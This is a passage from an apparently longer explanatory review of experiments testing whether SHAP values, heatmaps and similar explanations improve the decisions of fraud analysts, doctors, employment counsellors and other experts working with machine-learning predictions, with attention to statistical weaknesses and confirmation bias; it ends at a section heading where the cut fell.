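In the written reflections from the first experiment, the students cited the model's confidence score more often than anything except the features themselves. Some used the SHAP values to correct the score in their heads. One group thought the model's probability was too low because the chart showed that a capital gain had reduced it, which made no sense for a prediction of high income. Weerts and colleagues find this reliance on the score worrying because raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. For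 example, a model may be right in far fewer than 80% of the cases it scores at 80%.

Studies of students are a weak test of the argument for showing SHAP values to experts, because students have much less experience to check the chart against than a professional who has reviewed thousands of payments.

### Three fraud analysts and a balanced sample

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three experienced fraud analysts. They reviewed real payments from an online retailer, with scores from the retailer's existing random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). All the payments had scores in the range where the model is unsure and a human has to decide.

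In the experiment's three stages, the analysts saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and then the data and score with an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method that follows a case through each decision tree and records how the prediction changes at each step. All three methods used the same display, which listed six features in red or green, so visual design could not favour one of them. But on average, only 41% of the features that SHAP listed for a payment also appeared in LIME's list for the same score.

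| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

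The researchers selected the payments so that half were frauds, which means random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. With the score alone, the professionals did hardly better. The score made them faster but less accurate, and adding SHAP values seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy while taking almost no extra time.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The drop in accuracy after the analysts saw the score had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because Jesus and colleagues had set their threshold at 0.10. The rise of 8.7 percentage points with SHAP values was not significant in their tests, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain from explanations as statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for the rise, which treats every payment as independent, runs from about zero to 18 points.

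The analysts saw a score but no recommendation, so there are no overrides to count. Their two kinds of error, missing frauds and blocking honest customers, give similar information. With SHAP values, the analysts caught more frauds and blocked fewer honest customers than with the score alone. If that pattern were real, it would mean they had become better at telling frauds from honest customers, because someone who only becomes more cautious or more lenient makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other.

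### The same analysts under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the first experiment's simplifications had shaped its results. They ran a second experiment with the same three analysts, retailer and explanation methods, but used payments the analysts had not seen and changed the conditions to match their ordinary work.

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
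| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of payments that were frauds | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior colleague |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features, irrelevant features |

The new measure of correctness depends on what each mistake costs. Blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value of the payment, because it carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. Approving a fraud costs three times the value of the payment, or 3.75 times as much as blocking an honest payment of the same value. The researchers chose these figures from data and conversations with the analysts, and their conclusions held when they varied the figures.

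Accuracy would have been a poor measure at the real fraud rate. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But she would miss every fraud and, if all payments had the same value, lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the real analysts lost in any condition.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Passed to a senior | Seconds per payment |
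| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
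| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost six percentage points (p = 0.03), and adding SHAP values did not raise it further. Accuracy was 0.3 points lower with SHAP values than with the score alone, with a rough 95% interval from five points lower to four or five points higher. A benefit as large as the one in the first experiment seems unlikely given these data, although a small one remains possible.

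None of the differences in revenue was significant. The score had raised accuracy because the analysts mistook fewer honest customers for fraudsters, while they caught about as many frauds as before. Avoiding those mistakes is worth much less revenue than catching frauds. Accuracy and revenue can diverge widely, since the analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it.

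The score alone cut the average time per payment by 28 seconds, but showing SHAP values as well added 16 seconds back (p = 0.01). These averages include a 600-second penalty for each payment that an analyst referred to a senior colleague. Fewer referrals accounted for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Of the 16 seconds added back, about six came from additional referrals and the other ten from slower decisions. SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, and they may have become quicker at reading or ignoring explanations later.

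The explanations may also have made the analysts more lenient. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' longer account of the experiment, analysts declined significantly fewer payments with explanations than with the score alone (p = 0.03), except when the explanations came from TreeInterpreter. With SHAP, they caught about 29 of the roughly 75 frauds in the sample, compared with 37 with the score alone, and blocked slightly fewer honest customers. The drop in frauds caught could be due to chance, but these results fit analysts approving more payments overall without getting better at telling fraudulent payments from honest ones.

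Much the same shift occurred with random features, so it is hard to attribute the shift to anything specific in the SHAP values. The analysts did notice whether an explanation made sense. They said they had good information for 64% of payments with SHAP values and 54% with the score alone, and they rated random and irrelevant explanations much worse than no explanation. Yet their decisions were about equally good in all of these conditions.

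Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals in the data as the analysts do, and so saves them time without giving them new information. Chen and Talwalkar describe a follow-up with simulated experts, in which researchers trained machine-learning models to classify the payments from the information on the analysts' screen, including the explanations. The results agreed with the negative findings from the human analysts. Such models do not reason as people do, but researchers can use them to test whether a display contains information that helps to predict fraud.

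### Why the two fraud experiments disagree

Accuracy depends on the share of payments that are frauds, but the difference in that share can't by itself explain why the two experiments disagree. If 15% of the payments in the first experiment had been frauds, and the analysts had made each kind of error at the same rate, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data only, 72% with the score and 79% with SHAP values. The score would still have looked harmful and SHAP values helpful. With the same assumption about errors and a fraud rate of 50%, accuracy in the second experiment would have been about 65% with the data only, 69% with the score and 64% with SHAP values, so the score would still have looked helpful and SHAP values useless.

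Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest that the analysts' expectations played a part. People who are used to seeing few frauds will approve too many payments when half of them are fraudulent. That could explain the low accuracy throughout the first experiment, but not why adding the score lowered it further.

Chance could plausibly explain much of the rest. With 200 payments, an accuracy of 51% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. An unluckily low result in the score-only stage would make the score look harmful and SHAP values look helpful, because both conclusions depend on that figure. The second experiment used more than twice as many payments in the score-only condition, so its result deserves more weight.

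Both experiments used only three analysts, too few to represent a profession. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, which mixes the effect of each display with the effects of practice and fatigue. In the second experiment, they received no feedback on their decisions as they went along. They told the researchers that this was an important difference from their normal work, where they do get feedback. With feedback, they might have learned which SHAP values to take seriously.

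### Anaesthesiologists and low blood oxygen

The best-known positive result comes from a medical paper, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2018). The paper presents Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) from the records of about 50,000 operations. Prescience displays a patient's risk relative to the normal risk and shows how much features such as body mass index and the volume of each breath contribute to it.

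Five practising anaesthesiologists estimated the risk of hypoxaemia from replays of recorded operations. In 198 cases, they judged before the operation whether the patient would develop it at any point. In 523 others, they judged at a moment during the operation whether it would happen within five minutes. Each doctor had help from Prescience in about half of the cases, and nobody judged the same case both with and without help.

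The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a doctor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to develop hypoxaemia than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with the explained prediction | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
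| During the operation | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both gains were large and statistically significant (p < 0.0001). But a doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the model's number would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the doctors who saw the explanation. The prediction alone could therefore account for the whole improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticised this experiment for having no prediction-only condition, without which it can't show whether SHAP values contributed anything.

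Lundberg and colleagues conclude that when the doctors moved their estimates away from the model's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Because the doctors were estimating risks, these changes are only the nearest equivalent to overrides, but on balance they made the estimates worse. SHAP values may have prevented or encouraged some harmful changes. The doctors improved because they adopted much of the model's information, which is a different skill from catching its errors.

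The cases were also harder than ordinary ones. The University of Washington, where the team worked, said when announcing the 2018 paper that the researchers had picked moments that are difficult to predict, such as when oxygen stays level for ten minutes and then drops. The much-quoted estimate that Prescience could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States also needs care, because it assumes that doctors currently anticipate 15% of episodes and credits the system as a whole rather than the explanations alone.

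SHAP has since become the dominant method for explaining prediction models in anaesthesia, according to a review by Wang, Song and Wang (2026), *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. They add that hospitals have hardly adopted these models at the bedside and that the field still has no standard way to evaluate the explanations.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a radiology test

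Explanations can help experts make better decisions than they would with the prediction alone. The clearest demonstration is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which used image heatmaps rather than SHAP values. A heatmap colours the parts of a picture that matter most to the model's output. The researchers randomly assigned experts to see either a score from 0 to 100 or the same score with a heatmap, so any difference between the groups came from the heatmap.

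In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. Senoner and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on images with and without a defect or lesion, even though far fewer images had one.

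| | Score only | Score with heatmap | Model alone | Gain from heatmap (approximate 95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory workers | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 7.7 points (3 to 12) |
| Radiologists | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 4.7 points (1 to 8) |

Workers and radiologists who saw heatmaps took no longer to decide than their peers who didn't. The workers spent about five seconds on each board, and the radiologists spent between ten and eleven seconds on each X-ray.

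The experts knew that a model score below 90 indicated a possible defect or lesion, so Senoner and colleagues could count how often the experts overruled the model when it was right and when it was wrong. We can use the published rates to calculate how many overrides of each kind an average participant made.

| Average per participant | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
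| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Model's right answers | 195 | 195 | 45 | 45 |
| Harmful overrides | 12.7 | 2.7 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Productive overrides | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Correct final decisions | 186.6 | 197.1 | 35.5 | 39.5 |

In both settings, nearly all of the improvement came from fewer harmful overrides. The factory workers also caught more of the model's errors with heatmaps, overruling 96.9% of its wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% without them (p = 0.007). But the model was wrong about only five boards, so this added half a correct decision per worker, while the drop in harmful overrides added ten.

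The radiologists caught slightly fewer of the model's errors with heatmaps, overruling 50.8% of its wrong predictions compared with 57.7% without them. Only five X-rays were involved, so this difference may mean little. The experiment shows that heatmaps can stop doctors from rejecting a model's correct predictions, but it provides no evidence that explanations help them notice when a model is wrong.

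Whether the model outperformed the radiologists also depends on the measure of accuracy. When every X-ray counts equally, the model did much better than the radiologists with or without heatmaps, getting 45 of 50 right. On balanced accuracy, the radiologists with heatmaps did slightly better than the model, because they found 90.4% of the lesions and the model found 71.4%. They also raised many false alarms, which a hospital might accept if a false alarm leads to an extra scan and a missed lesion leads to an untreated cancer. Heatmaps reduced the radiologists' false alarms without changing the share of lesions they found.

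SHAP values may not work in the same way. A heatmap marks a spot on the board where the worker can check whether a component is missing. If the board looks perfect there, the worker has direct evidence of a false alarm. A SHAP chart shows a feature whose value is usually on the screen already, and an analyst who reads that a new device raised the risk of fraud still has to work out whether this customer is honest. The factory workers also had a photograph of a faultless board for comparison, which fraud analysts do not have for customers.

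In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI*, explanations also improved on the prediction alone, but they too differ from a chart of SHAP values.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with the AI's prediction alone in one phase and with explanations in another. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

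Results from one kind of task may not apply to another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which separates the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation by revealing them in stages, concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task. For SHAP values in medicine, the 2025 experiment on blood orders had the right comparison group but did not establish whether the clinicians' final orders were better.

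## What happens when an explanation contradicts what the expert believes?

In a European employment service, counsellors who saw SHAP values made less accurate decisions than those who saw only the model's prediction. The gap was largest when the explanation listed a feature that seemed to affect the model's prediction and the counsellors' judgement in opposite ways. Experiments with property experts and fashion retailers suggest some reasons. People learn more readily from an explanation that matches what they already believe, and people who think they understand a model may overrule it too often.

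### A risk score for the newly unemployed

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment that ran from October 2019 to June 2020. When someone registers as unemployed with this service, a counsellor must assess their risk of long-term unemployment, meaning involuntarily out of work for a year or more. To help, the researchers trained a model using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The model used 95 features, 89 about the jobseeker and six about the job centre, and produced a probability and a label of low, medium or high risk.

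At three randomly chosen job centres, 79 counsellors saw SHAP values along with the model's probability and label. At three others, 77 counsellors saw only the probability and the label. The SHAP panel listed the six features that had raised the risk most for a high-risk prediction, the six that had lowered it most for a low-risk prediction, and the top three in each direction for a medium-risk prediction. Counsellors then kept or replaced the label and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

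Counsellors who were given a high-risk label with SHAP values therefore saw six features that supported the label and none that had lowered the predicted risk.

These labels can matter a great deal to jobseekers. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes a similar system at Portugal's national employment agency, where counsellors see a risk label before assigning people to retraining, CV help or job-search training.

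### Inferring a disagreement about graduates

Wan and colleagues did not ask the counsellors directly what they believed about unemployment, but inferred it from decisions in the group without SHAP values. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, leaving a short list of features.

They first used it to predict the model's output. College education was associated with a prediction of long-term unemployment, but the association was weak (a coefficient of 0.127) compared with that for receiving a social integration subsidy (1.163).

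Wan and colleagues then used it to predict whether counsellors lowered, kept or raised the model's label. College education had the largest coefficients on the list for lowering the label (0.464) and for raising it (−0.389). Its coefficient for keeping the label was −0.075. The odds of lowering the label rather than keeping it were therefore about 1.7 times as high for graduates as for otherwise similar jobseekers. They concluded that the model associated college education with a higher risk, while the counsellors associated it with a lower one.

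The evidence for the counsellors' side of this disagreement is indirect. A counsellor who lowers the label for graduates must think the model exaggerates their risk, but she doesn't have to think a degree reduces that risk. The regression also pools all the counsellors, so some may have agreed with the model.

### Where accuracy fell

The main analysis covers 5,728 predictions of high risk. Counsellors could override these only to medium or low, and the researchers counted either rating as a prediction that the person would not become long-term unemployed. They compared the accuracy of the final assessments in the two groups, adjusting for the model's risk score and the time of year.

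When college education was not among the six features listed in the panel, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in the SHAP group than in the other group (p < 0.05). When it was listed, the gap was 10.4 points wider (p < 0.001; 95% interval about 4.5 to 16.3), for a total of 13.9 points. The researchers knew which features the panel would have listed for every jobseeker in the other group, so they could divide both groups' cases in the same way.

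A second regression separates the labels that counsellors kept from those they overrode. It gives differences in accuracy but no baseline, so the table assumes that counsellors without SHAP values were right 70% of the time when they kept the label and college education was not a listed feature. The other figures follow from the published coefficients. The last column shows the difference in confidence on the five-point scale.

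| | Accuracy without SHAP | Accuracy with SHAP | Difference in accuracy | Difference in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College not listed, label kept | 70.0% (assumed) | 67.6% | −2.4 points | −0.01 |
| College not listed, label overridden | 26.7% | 29.0% | +2.3 points | +0.10 |
| College listed, label kept | 69.1% | 61.8% | −7.3 points | +0.17 |
| College listed, label overridden | 53.5% | 34.3% | −19.2 points | −0.06 |

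The harm was concentrated in overrides of predictions that listed college education, where the loss was 16.6 points larger than expected from the other rows (p < 0.01). The 7.3-point decline for kept labels is less certain because neither of the coefficients behind it was significant on its own.

When counsellors without SHAP values overrode these predictions, they were right about 27 percentage points more often than when they overrode other high-risk predictions, so their doubts about the model's treatment of graduates may have had some basis. Among counsellors who saw SHAP values, this advantage was only about five points, so the explanation seems to have made those doubts less useful.

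Because the prediction is yes-or-no, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. With the assumed starting level of 70%, overrides that involved college education would have slightly improved accuracy without SHAP values and reduced it with them. With a starting level of 60%, they would have reduced accuracy in both groups, but by much more with SHAP values.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the panel drew counsellors' attention to the feature they disputed and away from the others. Suppose the model gives a graduate an 80% risk, with five percentage points coming from college education, and the threshold for a high-risk label is 60%. A counsellor who thinks this contribution is completely wrong should lower the risk to 75%, which is still high. If she changes the label to medium instead, she rejects the whole prediction because of one small part of it.

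The data fit this account but do not prove it, because counsellors chose what to override after seeing the explanation. SHAP values may have led them to override different predictions, more predictions, or both. The overall loss of 13.9 points does not depend on that choice, so it is better evidence of harm than the split between kept and overridden labels.

### More confident and less accurate

The counsellors' confidence didn't reflect these losses well. When college education was on the list and they kept the high-risk label, counsellors with SHAP values were 0.17 points more confident than those without, although they were probably less accurate. When they overrode the label, they were 0.06 points less confident than those without. SHAP values had raised confidence in other overrides by 0.10 points, so listing college education lowered it by 0.16 points.

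Wan and colleagues think the list reduced confusion for counsellors who went along with the model and made the conflict more obvious to those who did not. The counsellors who went along with it had apparently found a reason to accept a prediction that had puzzled them.

In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) examined what happens when explanation and belief agree. They identified the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final assessments, including age and previous long-term unemployment, and counted how many of them were among the six features with the largest SHAP values. The table gives average confidence at the two extremes of this count.

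| Features in common | Confidence without SHAP | Confidence with SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Unfamiliar explanations lowered confidence by 0.25 points compared with no explanation, while familiar ones raised it by only 0.04. Wan and colleagues attribute this pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. But a counsellor who becomes less sure when the model's reasons look strange may be reacting sensibly.

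The seven features also may not represent the counsellors' own beliefs, because the counsellors made their final assessments after seeing the model's label. Five of the seven also appear in the later paper's list of features that best predict the model's output, so a large overlap could mean that the explanation showed the features the model usually relies on. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with features that predicted overrides. Again, SHAP values increased confidence more when the overlap was larger, by between 0.10 and 0.27 points.

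*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a later study of a different task, found no such effect on average. Users looked at the explanations and valued them, but the explanations did not significantly change users' acceptance of the recommendations or confidence in their decisions. The analysis did not separate explanations that matched users' beliefs from those that contradicted them, so it could have missed opposite effects like those among the employment counsellors.

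### Six job centres and a pandemic

The employment experiment has rare strengths: professionals made real decisions, the comparison group saw the prediction, and the researchers later checked what happened to the jobseekers. But the evidence for harm is weaker than the p-values suggest.

The researchers randomised six job centres rather than the 5,728 individual decisions. There are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even a result in which all three SHAP centres did worse than the other three would occur by chance one time in 20. The standard errors in the published analysis do not appear to account for similarities between decisions made in the same centre. Counsellors in the two groups did not differ significantly in age, education, tenure or gender, but they did in the number of jobseekers they saw each month (p = 0.04).

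The further fall of 10.4 points is harder to attribute to differences between the centres than the first 3.5. If the SHAP centres had less capable counsellors, accuracy would be lower there whether or not college education was on the list. The further fall would require a difference specific to these jobseekers, such as local demand for graduates or how well counsellors knew the graduate job market. Such a difference is quite possible with three centres on each side.

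A Swiss experiment shows how to avoid the problem. In *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*, Arni (2026) registered details of a trial that ran in the canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014 and covered 3,183 spells of unemployment. For each jobseeker, software decided at random whether the caseworker would see a prediction of how long that person would stay unemployed, so each caseworker had some clients with a prediction and some without. The trial did not test explanations, but the same design could compare predictions with and without SHAP values inside one office.

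The evidence for this conflict also comes from a single feature, college education. Jobseekers for whom it ranked among the top six features may differ from others in many ways, and the result might not hold for a disagreement about age or nationality. The result would be more convincing if accuracy had also fallen for other disputed features, but the analysis found a drop only for this one.

The pandemic is another difficulty, because everyone who registered during the experiment spent at least part of the following year in it, while the model had learned from earlier data. High-risk predictions made in the first half of 2020 were about eight percentage points more likely to end in a correct assessment than those made in late 2019, perhaps because more people than usual stayed unemployed. In those conditions, a counsellor who lowered a graduate's risk because they expected the graduate to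 find work quickly was more likely to be wrong, but might have been right in an ordinary year.

The pandemic alone can't explain why the two groups differed, because both went through it. But if SHAP values led counsellors to lower the risk ratings of more graduates, the pandemic would have made that habit look worse than it normally is. Wan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the period of the pilot.

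Finally, the counsellors never learned which of their assessments turned out to be right, so they could not discover that their overrides for graduates were going wrong or that the model's recommendations had some merit. Feedback might have changed this. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, pricing managers at the fashion chain Zara overrode their software less once they received clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions, and the change was strong among those who had overridden it most. Employment counsellors would have to wait a year for comparable information.

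### Property experts revise their beliefs

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured beliefs directly in *Expl(AI)ned* instead of inferring them from overrides. They recruited 153 experts through a German real-estate association and asked them to estimate apartments' listing prices per square metre. The apartments differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district.

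The experts first used sliders to show how many euros they thought each characteristic added to or took from an apartment's price. They then priced eight apartments with no help, with a model's prediction, or with the prediction and SHAP values. Afterwards, they set the sliders again without help, and the change in their settings shows what they had learned.

Experts who saw only the prediction changed their sliders by an average of €165, about the same as experts who had no help (€166). Experts who also saw SHAP values changed theirs by €299, and their later beliefs moved towards the SHAP values and depended less on their initial beliefs. Those who saw only the prediction learned almost nothing about how the model weighed each characteristic, which they would have had to work out by comparing apartments.

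The experts learned more from some SHAP values than from others. Bauer and colleagues called a SHAP value confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's first belief and conflicting if it had the opposite sign. About half of the values were confirming. The table shows how much the expert's later belief changed for each extra euro in the SHAP value.

| First belief | Conflicting SHAP value | Confirming SHAP value |
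| --- | --- | --- |
| All | €0.30 | €0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | €0.34 | €0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | €0.15 | €0.45 |

A SHAP value of €600 accounted for about €180 of an expert's later belief if it conflicted with their initial belief, and about €280 if it agreed. Explanations changed the minds of experts who disagreed with them, but less than they reinforced the views of experts who already agreed.

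The asymmetry was clearest for beliefs that the experts held with confidence. For their other beliefs, the difference between confirming and conflicting values could be due to chance. This fits *What's the Difference?* (2026), which lists a firm commitment to the initial belief among the conditions that strengthen confirmation bias. But only 222 of the roughly 700 beliefs in this analysis were held with confidence, and the gap between the confident and less confident beliefs could also be due to chance.

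Confidence can make people resist AI advice even when the advice comes without an explanation. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* examined cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%.

Bauer and colleagues regard the asymmetry as a bias, because someone who followed the rules of probability would not give evidence less weight just because it is unwelcome. That holds only if the experts knew how reliable the SHAP values were. An expert who is unsure about the model has good reason to trust it less when it contradicts something she knows well, just as she would trust a colleague less. The experiment can't show whether the experts were right to give contradictory explanations less weight, because that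 depends on whether their first beliefs were correct.

### From Frankfurt to Chemnitz

At the end of the experiment, each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz without any help. Chemnitz is a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne had associated a high share of Green voters with about €650 more per square metre and a low share with about €610 less.

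| Average estimate for Chemnitz | No earlier help | Earlier predictions | Earlier predictions with SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low share of Green voters | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High share of Green voters | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen SHAP values applied the same pattern to a city the model was not trained on. They valued the apartment €1,600 to €2,000 lower in districts with few Green voters, about three times the effect shown in the explanations. These averages come from small groups and one apartment per person, so the exact sizes are unreliable. The accuracy of the estimates did not differ significantly between the groups.

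An expert can therefore apply a mistaken explanation to later decisions made without the model. An employer who checked only the decisions made with the model would not notice this.

People's beliefs can change without a change in how often they rely on a model. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants chose whether to let an AI price a house or to use their own estimate. Those who saw feature importance scores were no more likely to choose the AI than those who saw no explanation. A count of such choices could miss the effect seen in the property experts' slider settings.

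### When agreement does the damage

Explanations that confirm what people believe can also lead to harmful overrides. Bauer and colleagues found this in a separate experiment with 607 lay participants and LIME explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about experts and SHAP. Participants decided whether to invest with borrowers described by ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness. An AI predicted whether each borrower would repay, and one group also saw how much each trait contributed to the prediction.

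Participants already suspected that highly competitive people would not repay, and the explanations supported this suspicion. When the AI nevertheless predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, participants with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. In these cases, participants with explanations made the right decision 53.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for those without. These accuracy rates almost exactly match the share of predictions each group followed, so nearly all of the overruled predictions must have been right.

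The AI's prediction that the borrower would repay already accounted for competitiveness. A participant who rejected the prediction because competitiveness made a large negative contribution was counting that trait twice. SHAP values carry the same risk, because each one is already part of the prediction it explains.

Participants' overall accuracy was 57.5% with explanations and 63.1% with predictions alone. The gap remained when they later decided without help (56.5% against 62.7%). Distrust doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both groups expected the AI to be right about 71% of the time.

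Explanations that contradicted a belief had a shorter-lived effect. Participants had relied most on how agreeable a borrower was, but the explanations showed that this trait hardly affected the AI's output. Participants gave the trait less weight while they could see the explanations, then went back to their old view.

### Fashion retailers and a simple formula

Experts may also overrule a model more often because they think they understand it. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a large fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each store. The experiment compared two models and did not use SHAP values.

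Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* explains that employees made half of their decisions with an interpretable model and half with an opaque one. The interpretable model was a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. The opaque model used machine learning and drew on 16 weeks of sales, along with information such as promotions and holidays. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and performed better with it, even though the two models performed similarly. Overruling the interpretable model led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

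The researchers interviewed ten of the decision-makers, along with two developers and two managers. When a recommendation from the simple model looked odd, employees invented an explanation based on recent sales and then corrected the supposed mistake. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. Employees could not troubleshoot the opaque model in this way.

Something similar may have happened in the job centres, but the comparison there has two weaknesses. The employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, which gave them another reason to accept its advice. The two models also used different data, so they would have made different recommendations. A better test would compare responses to the same model's recommendation with and without its reasoning, as the employment experiment did.

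### When the expert has a point

Wan and colleagues point out that an expert's beliefs may contain useful information that the model lacks, in which case conflict between the two can improve decisions. The doctor who objects when asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk score has such information. Flemish employment counsellors also appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers, according to *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024).

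A SHAP value shows that having a degree raised the predicted risk, but not why. The association might reflect a real pattern, such as local graduates searching longer for suitable jobs, or a few unusual cases in the training data. Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors how the model was trained and what might explain such associations, so that they can judge whether their own knowledge justifies disagreeing with the model.

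The researchers also conclude that an organisation cannot know in advance whether this kind of conflict will help or hurt. The employment service had to wait for the outcomes, which the researchers collected 18 months after the experiment ended.

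## Do SHAP values show when a model weighs a feature wrongly?

SHAP values alone don't show whether a model weighs a feature wrongly. A feature is weighed wrongly when its effect on the model's output is too large, too small or in the wrong direction for the task. A SHAP value measures that effect, but judging whether the effect suits the task takes outside knowledge. The value also depends on technical choices that a bar chart doesn't display, so two correct SHAP charts of the same prediction can attribute it to different features.

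### Three questions behind one bar

Suppose a counsellor at the employment service sees that being 56 or older raised a jobseeker's predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The bar can seem to answer three questions:

- Did the model use the jobseeker's age?
- Does age help to predict long-term unemployment in the data?
- Does being 56 or older cause people to stay unemployed?

Wan and colleagues use this example to warn that counsellors can easily mistake an explanation of the software for an explanation of the labour market. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the program's output, regardless of what causes the real-world outcome.

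The pneumonia models that gave low risk scores to patients with asthma show how the answers can differ. The models used asthma, and asthma did predict survival in the records, but intensive treatment protected the patients. Whether the models weighed asthma wrongly depends on the task. A SHAP chart would look the same whether the models were used to forecast deaths under the hospitals' usual care, where the low scores were reasonable, or to decide who could safely go home, where they were dangerous.

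A large or surprising SHAP value doesn't by itself mean the model weighs the feature wrongly, because the feature may stand in for something missing from the data, as asthma stood in for treatment, or its effect may depend on another feature.

A prediction can also be wrong when its SHAP values look sensible. For example, a fraud model may flag an honest customer who has just moved house and bought a new phone. Mismatched addresses and new devices often accompany fraud, so an analyst may find nothing wrong with how the model weighs them. The model is wrong because it has no data about the move. Other wrong predictions involve no fault in the model. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of dying and ten die, its estimate was right for the group, even though the label "low risk" turned out wrong for those ten.

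### Two ways to leave out a feature

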